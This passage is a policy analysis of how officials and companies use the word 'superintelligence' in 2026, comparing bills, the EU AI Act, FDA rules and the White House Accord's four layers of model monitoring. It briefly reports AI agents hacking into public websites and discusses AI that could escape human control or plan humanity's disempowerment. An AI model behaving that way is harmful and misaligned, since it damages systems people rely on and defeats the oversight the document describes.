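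Some companies have followed. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* cites a CNBC report that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX switched to "super intelligence" on their earnings calls about a month after the order. The chief executives of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet continued to say "AI". In July 2025, Zuckerberg had defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". The way he used the word in 2026 fits any AI product, including one that fails his earlier definition because it is worse than people at something.

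In June 2025 Microsoft applied the word to a single field, announcing progress towards "medical superintelligence" with software that guides language models through a diagnosis one question or test at a time. The software solved up to 85.5% of a set of difficult published cases, whereas 21 practising doctors averaged 20%. The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools, so the result doesn't show how the software compares with doctors as they normally work.

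Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* reports an objection from David Krueger, an AI professor who founded the advocacy group Evitable. He says "superintelligence" already refers to vastly superhuman AI, which would be very difficult or impossible to control. If officials use the word for a website that answers questions about passports, people may find it harder to understand a warning about the systems Krueger means.

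### Definitions in bills and public statements

Three other texts define superintelligence in order to restrict or study it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a federal testing programme. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by the independent senator Bernie Sanders and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar, summarises a September 2026 bill that would make superintelligence illegal.

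The table sets these beside Trump's order and Zuckerberg's definition. The two middle columns are inferences from the wording.

| Source | Main test | Retinal classifier | Frontier model, 2026 | Consequence of meeting the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Counts as "artificial intelligence" in US law | Yes | Yes | Agencies use the new name |
| Zuckerberg, 2025 | Surpasses human intelligence "in every way" | No | No | None |
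| Future of Life Institute | Can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | No | No | Signatories want a ban |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Can "match or exceed" people across "most domains or tasks", and meets two further conditions | No | Debatable | Officials propose ways to prevent or manage it |
| Sanders and Casar (summary) | Can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | No | Arguably yes | Ban, with up to 20 years in prison |

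Only Trump's order covers the retinal classifier. The signatories of the 2025 statement deliberately leave such systems out. The Future of Life Institute distinguishes superintelligence from "AI tools", which it thinks could help people flourish. It wants to prohibit superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and controllably.

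Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a superintelligence must also be able to work autonomously for long periods on broad goals, and "potentially" be able to change itself in ways that could "plausibly" escape human control. Those two qualifiers make the last condition easier to meet. A system also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to have all three characteristics. The classifier has none of these characteristics.

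But the duties in that bill would apply to anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not the system is superintelligent. Developers would have to join the testing programme and hand over code, training data or model parameters on request. Those who did not comply would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day. Officials would use the definition of superintelligence to assess whether the tested systems might reach that level and to propose responses, which could include nationalisation.

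By a rough estimate, this threshold is about 35 million times higher than the number of operations used to train the retinal network. The estimate assumes that training took 10¹¹ operations per photograph and used one photograph from each of the 284,335 patients a hundred times, for a total of about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

In the Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, the definition decides what is illegal, so small differences in wording matter. The sponsors' summary covers systems that match people across a broad range of domains, but Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a version that covers only AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". A model might be better than people in 30 domains out of 100, equal to them in another 30 and worse in 40. The summary's wording would probably ban this model, because it matches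 or exceeds people in 60 domains, which is arguably a broad range. The quoted version would not, because the model exceeds people in only 30.

Neither version specifies which people the model has to match. The summary's wording may well ban models that companies already sell if the standard is typical adults, but it would ban far fewer if the standard is the leading experts in each field. A developer facing prison would need to know which standard applies, and so would the proposed federal agency, whose job would include supervising the destruction of any superintelligence.

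The bill would also ban any system, however narrow, that is able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. A specialised hacking system might conceivably have this ability, but a chess engine or a retinal classifier could not.

Neither bill is law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the ban as unlikely to pass in a Congress with Republican majorities. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill, while the Speaker of the House had signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before the November elections.

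### What the law requires of a medical classifier

In the European Union and the United States, the duties of a classifier's maker depend mainly on what the classifier is for. EchoNext, for example, screens electrocardiograms for structural heart disease, and doctors use its results to decide who needs an ultrasound scan.

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, which is true of most diagnostic software. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, train and test it on suitable data, document how it works and show that it is accurate enough for its purpose.

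Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret their output correctly, and remain aware that people tend to trust machines too much. These people must also be able to disregard or override a system's output and to stop the system.

Article 14 does not require a cardiologist to see the pattern that EchoNext detects. A hospital could help its doctors interpret a score by telling them how often similar scores have been right in patients like theirs. The power to override is less useful to a doctor who cannot tell which answers are wrong. A hospital could instead tell doctors to order an ultrasound when they doubt an answer, which would also be human oversight.

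These duties do not apply yet. In 2026, the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses on a separate list, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's older medical device law still requires evidence that diagnostic software is safe and works.

Under the AI Act, different rules can apply to the same classifier depending on its use, even if its accuracy doesn't change. Researchers who train a network to predict sex from the retina purely for science are exempt. If a border agency used that network to sort travellers by sex, it would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that use biometric data to sort people by protected characteristics.

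In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the evidence for that intended use, as it did before clearing EchoNext.

In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises doctors from this review. The exemption applies only if doctors can independently check the basis for the software's recommendations and the software does not analyse medical images or signals. EchoNext meets neither condition because it analyses the heart's electrical signal and no cardiologist can fully check its reasons by looking at the tracing. Under American law, a doctor's inability to check a recommendation is therefore already a reason for official review, without any reference to superintelligence.

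### What the law requires of a frontier model

The EU regulates frontier models separately, as general-purpose AI models. A model poses "systemic risk" under the AI Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Regulators presume this if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. They can also designate models below that figure as posing systemic risk.

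The developer must test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, and must assess and reduce its risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

If a company builds a diagnostic product on a frontier model, the product has to meet the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and the model's developer keeps its separate duties. Article 14 does not apply to the model on its own. Regulators therefore need to know how the model was made, what it can do and what the product is for, but they don't have to decide whether the model is more intelligent than a doctor.

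The United States has no comparable federal law for general models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an executive order that asks developers to submit frontier models for voluntary review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Officials are to identify these models with a classified benchmark, so the review depends on measured capability. In June, three months before the order that renamed AI, the government also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to two models. It lifted the controls at the end of the month.

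The same models can fall under FDA review if a company offers them for a medical purpose. The agency looks at how a company describes and advertises its product, so a claim that a chatbot provides "medical superintelligence" could be evidence that the company intends it for diagnosis. The important word is "medical", because calling the same service a "medical assistant" could have the same effect.

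### Can the label change the law?

The label has almost no legal effect at present. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Arnold & Porter, finds that Trump's order alters no statute, creates no duties for private companies and contains no penalties. The duties in force in Europe depend on a system's use, computing power or capability, and an American hospital or developer has the same legal duties whatever it calls its systems.

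The order could still change the law indirectly. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" and to assess whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November. The order does not specify whether the proposal will become public, and only Congress could adopt it. Arnold & Porter warn that a broader or narrower definition could change which products fall under laws that rely on the current one.

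Suppose a law requires agencies to list the "artificial intelligence" they use. If Congress replaced that term with "Super Intelligence" and defined it as AI that exceeds people in most domains, agencies could leave a retinal classifier off the list. If Congress changed the term but kept the present definition, the list would stay the same. The definition determines the law's scope, but a new name gives lawmakers a reason to reconsider the definition.

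Trump has also suggested making the word compulsory. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reports that he said on 28 November that Paul Atkins, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon do this. International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* notes that he did not explain who would have to use it or how. The SEC regulates what public companies tell investors, so an SEC rule could oblige a company to describe ordinary software as superintelligent to investors who understand the word in its older sense.

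The other document from 29 September may matter more than the name. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out four layers of supervision:

- Companies monitor frontier models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
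- An independent outside auditor checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The Accord uses "Super Intelligence" in its title but covers only frontier models, while the order signed the same day uses the term for all AI. Goel (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'Super Intelligence', calls it 'much bigger than internet'*, quotes Trump as saying that the companies are "going to police themselves". The Accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, though its text leaves open turning the measures into law.

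The law firm Arnold & Porter explains how the Accord could have legal effects. Regulators could accuse a company of deceiving customers or investors if it signed the Accord and then ignored it. Customers could write the Accord's four layers into contracts, and courts might come to treat them as the normal standard of care, even for companies that never signed. These effects would follow from what the companies promised to do, and would be much the same if the Accord's title said "artificial intelligence" instead of "superintelligence".

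### Would the word make supervision more urgent?

People who call present systems superintelligent could argue that the word makes others take supervision seriously. It suggests a system that may outwit the people in charge, which is a better warning than "software" for a model that can get into computer networks. Smith, who thinks superintelligence is already here, also suggests limits on its autonomy.

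But the word can also support the opposite policy. Common Dreams reports that Trump told the United Nations his government would "only encourage superintelligence" and would not "rein it in". Both he and Sanders think the technology is extremely powerful, but Sanders used the same word the next day to argue for a ban.

Specific events seem to have created more urgency than the word "superintelligence" has. Solender links the new efforts in Congress to warnings from current and former employees of AI companies. He also quotes a letter in which Hawley and Blumenthal cite recent cases of AI agents hacking into public websites and conclude that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". A legislator can accept that argument without believing that the agents were superintelligent, because it depends only on the damage they did and their developers' failure to prevent it.

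The word also misleads people about what is urgent for a narrow system. The smaller public version of EchoNext gave probabilities for individual heart conditions that were much too high, and someone needs to correct them before doctors rely on them. A warning about superintelligence would not lead anyone to look for that fault, because it concerns systems that might outwit people, which EchoNext will not do.

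### Does it make people trust AI too much?

Tom's Guide argues that "superintelligence" suggests to users that a system knows better than they do. They might then check its answers less carefully or let it act for them more readily. The article also points out that the word leaves out what users need to know, such as how well a product works, where it makes mistakes and which answers a person should review.

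This is plausible, but Tom's Guide cites no experiment that measured the effect. Researchers could test it by showing doctors the same predictions, and describing the model as "AI" to a random half of them and as "medical superintelligence" to the rest. If the second group accepted more of the wrong predictions, the label would have made them less careful.

More trust can sometimes help, since the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave AI predictions too little weight. In the earlier example of a reviewer who overrides 100 of a model's 1,000 answers, 836 end up right. That number would rise to 878 if a flattering name led the reviewer to override only 50.

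But the name would also raise trust in bad models. If a model gets 600 answers right and a doctor working alone gets 800, a doctor who always defers to the model gets 200 fewer right. Trust helps only when it is placed in systems that have done well in tests, and the government uses the same name for every AI system. A doctor would learn more from the system's error rate on patients like the one being treated.

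The label could also distract people from who is responsible for a mistake. A hospital might blame an error on a superintelligence that nobody could have understood, even though the hospital chose the system, decided which patients to use it on and could have measured its errors. The EU's rules make this excuse harder to use by assigning duties to both the maker and the user of a high-risk system. The four layers in the Accord would also help if companies followed them, because they specify who must find and fix a problem.

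### Do narrow systems escape notice if the word is kept for future ones?

A narrow AI system can make decisions about thousands of people, and some narrow systems use evidence that doctors cannot see. If "superintelligence" refers only to future general systems, as Krueger and the Future of Life Institute use it, people may conclude that anything narrower is safe. Contrasting it with "AI tools" encourages this conclusion, because a tool sounds like something its user controls.

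Calling narrow systems "superintelligent" would not make them easier to oversee, because the term would then cover both EchoNext and a spam filter. Lawmakers can instead regulate narrow systems by their use. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes deciding which emergency patients get care first. A crude program that did this would be high-risk even if any nurse could do it better. AnomalyMatch would not be high-risk, even though it searches telescope images faster than any team could.

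Lists of uses have gaps, however. A narrow model that designs toxic molecules is not a medical device and is not on the EU's list. It would probably also fall far below the computing-power thresholds for general models. Laws against chemical weapons would apply to a person who made the poison, but nobody would have to test the model before its release.

The Sanders–Casar bill would close part of this gap. According to Common Dreams, it would also prohibit using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. That rule would apply to small specialised models as well as frontier models, and a court could enforce it without deciding whether a model was superintelligent.
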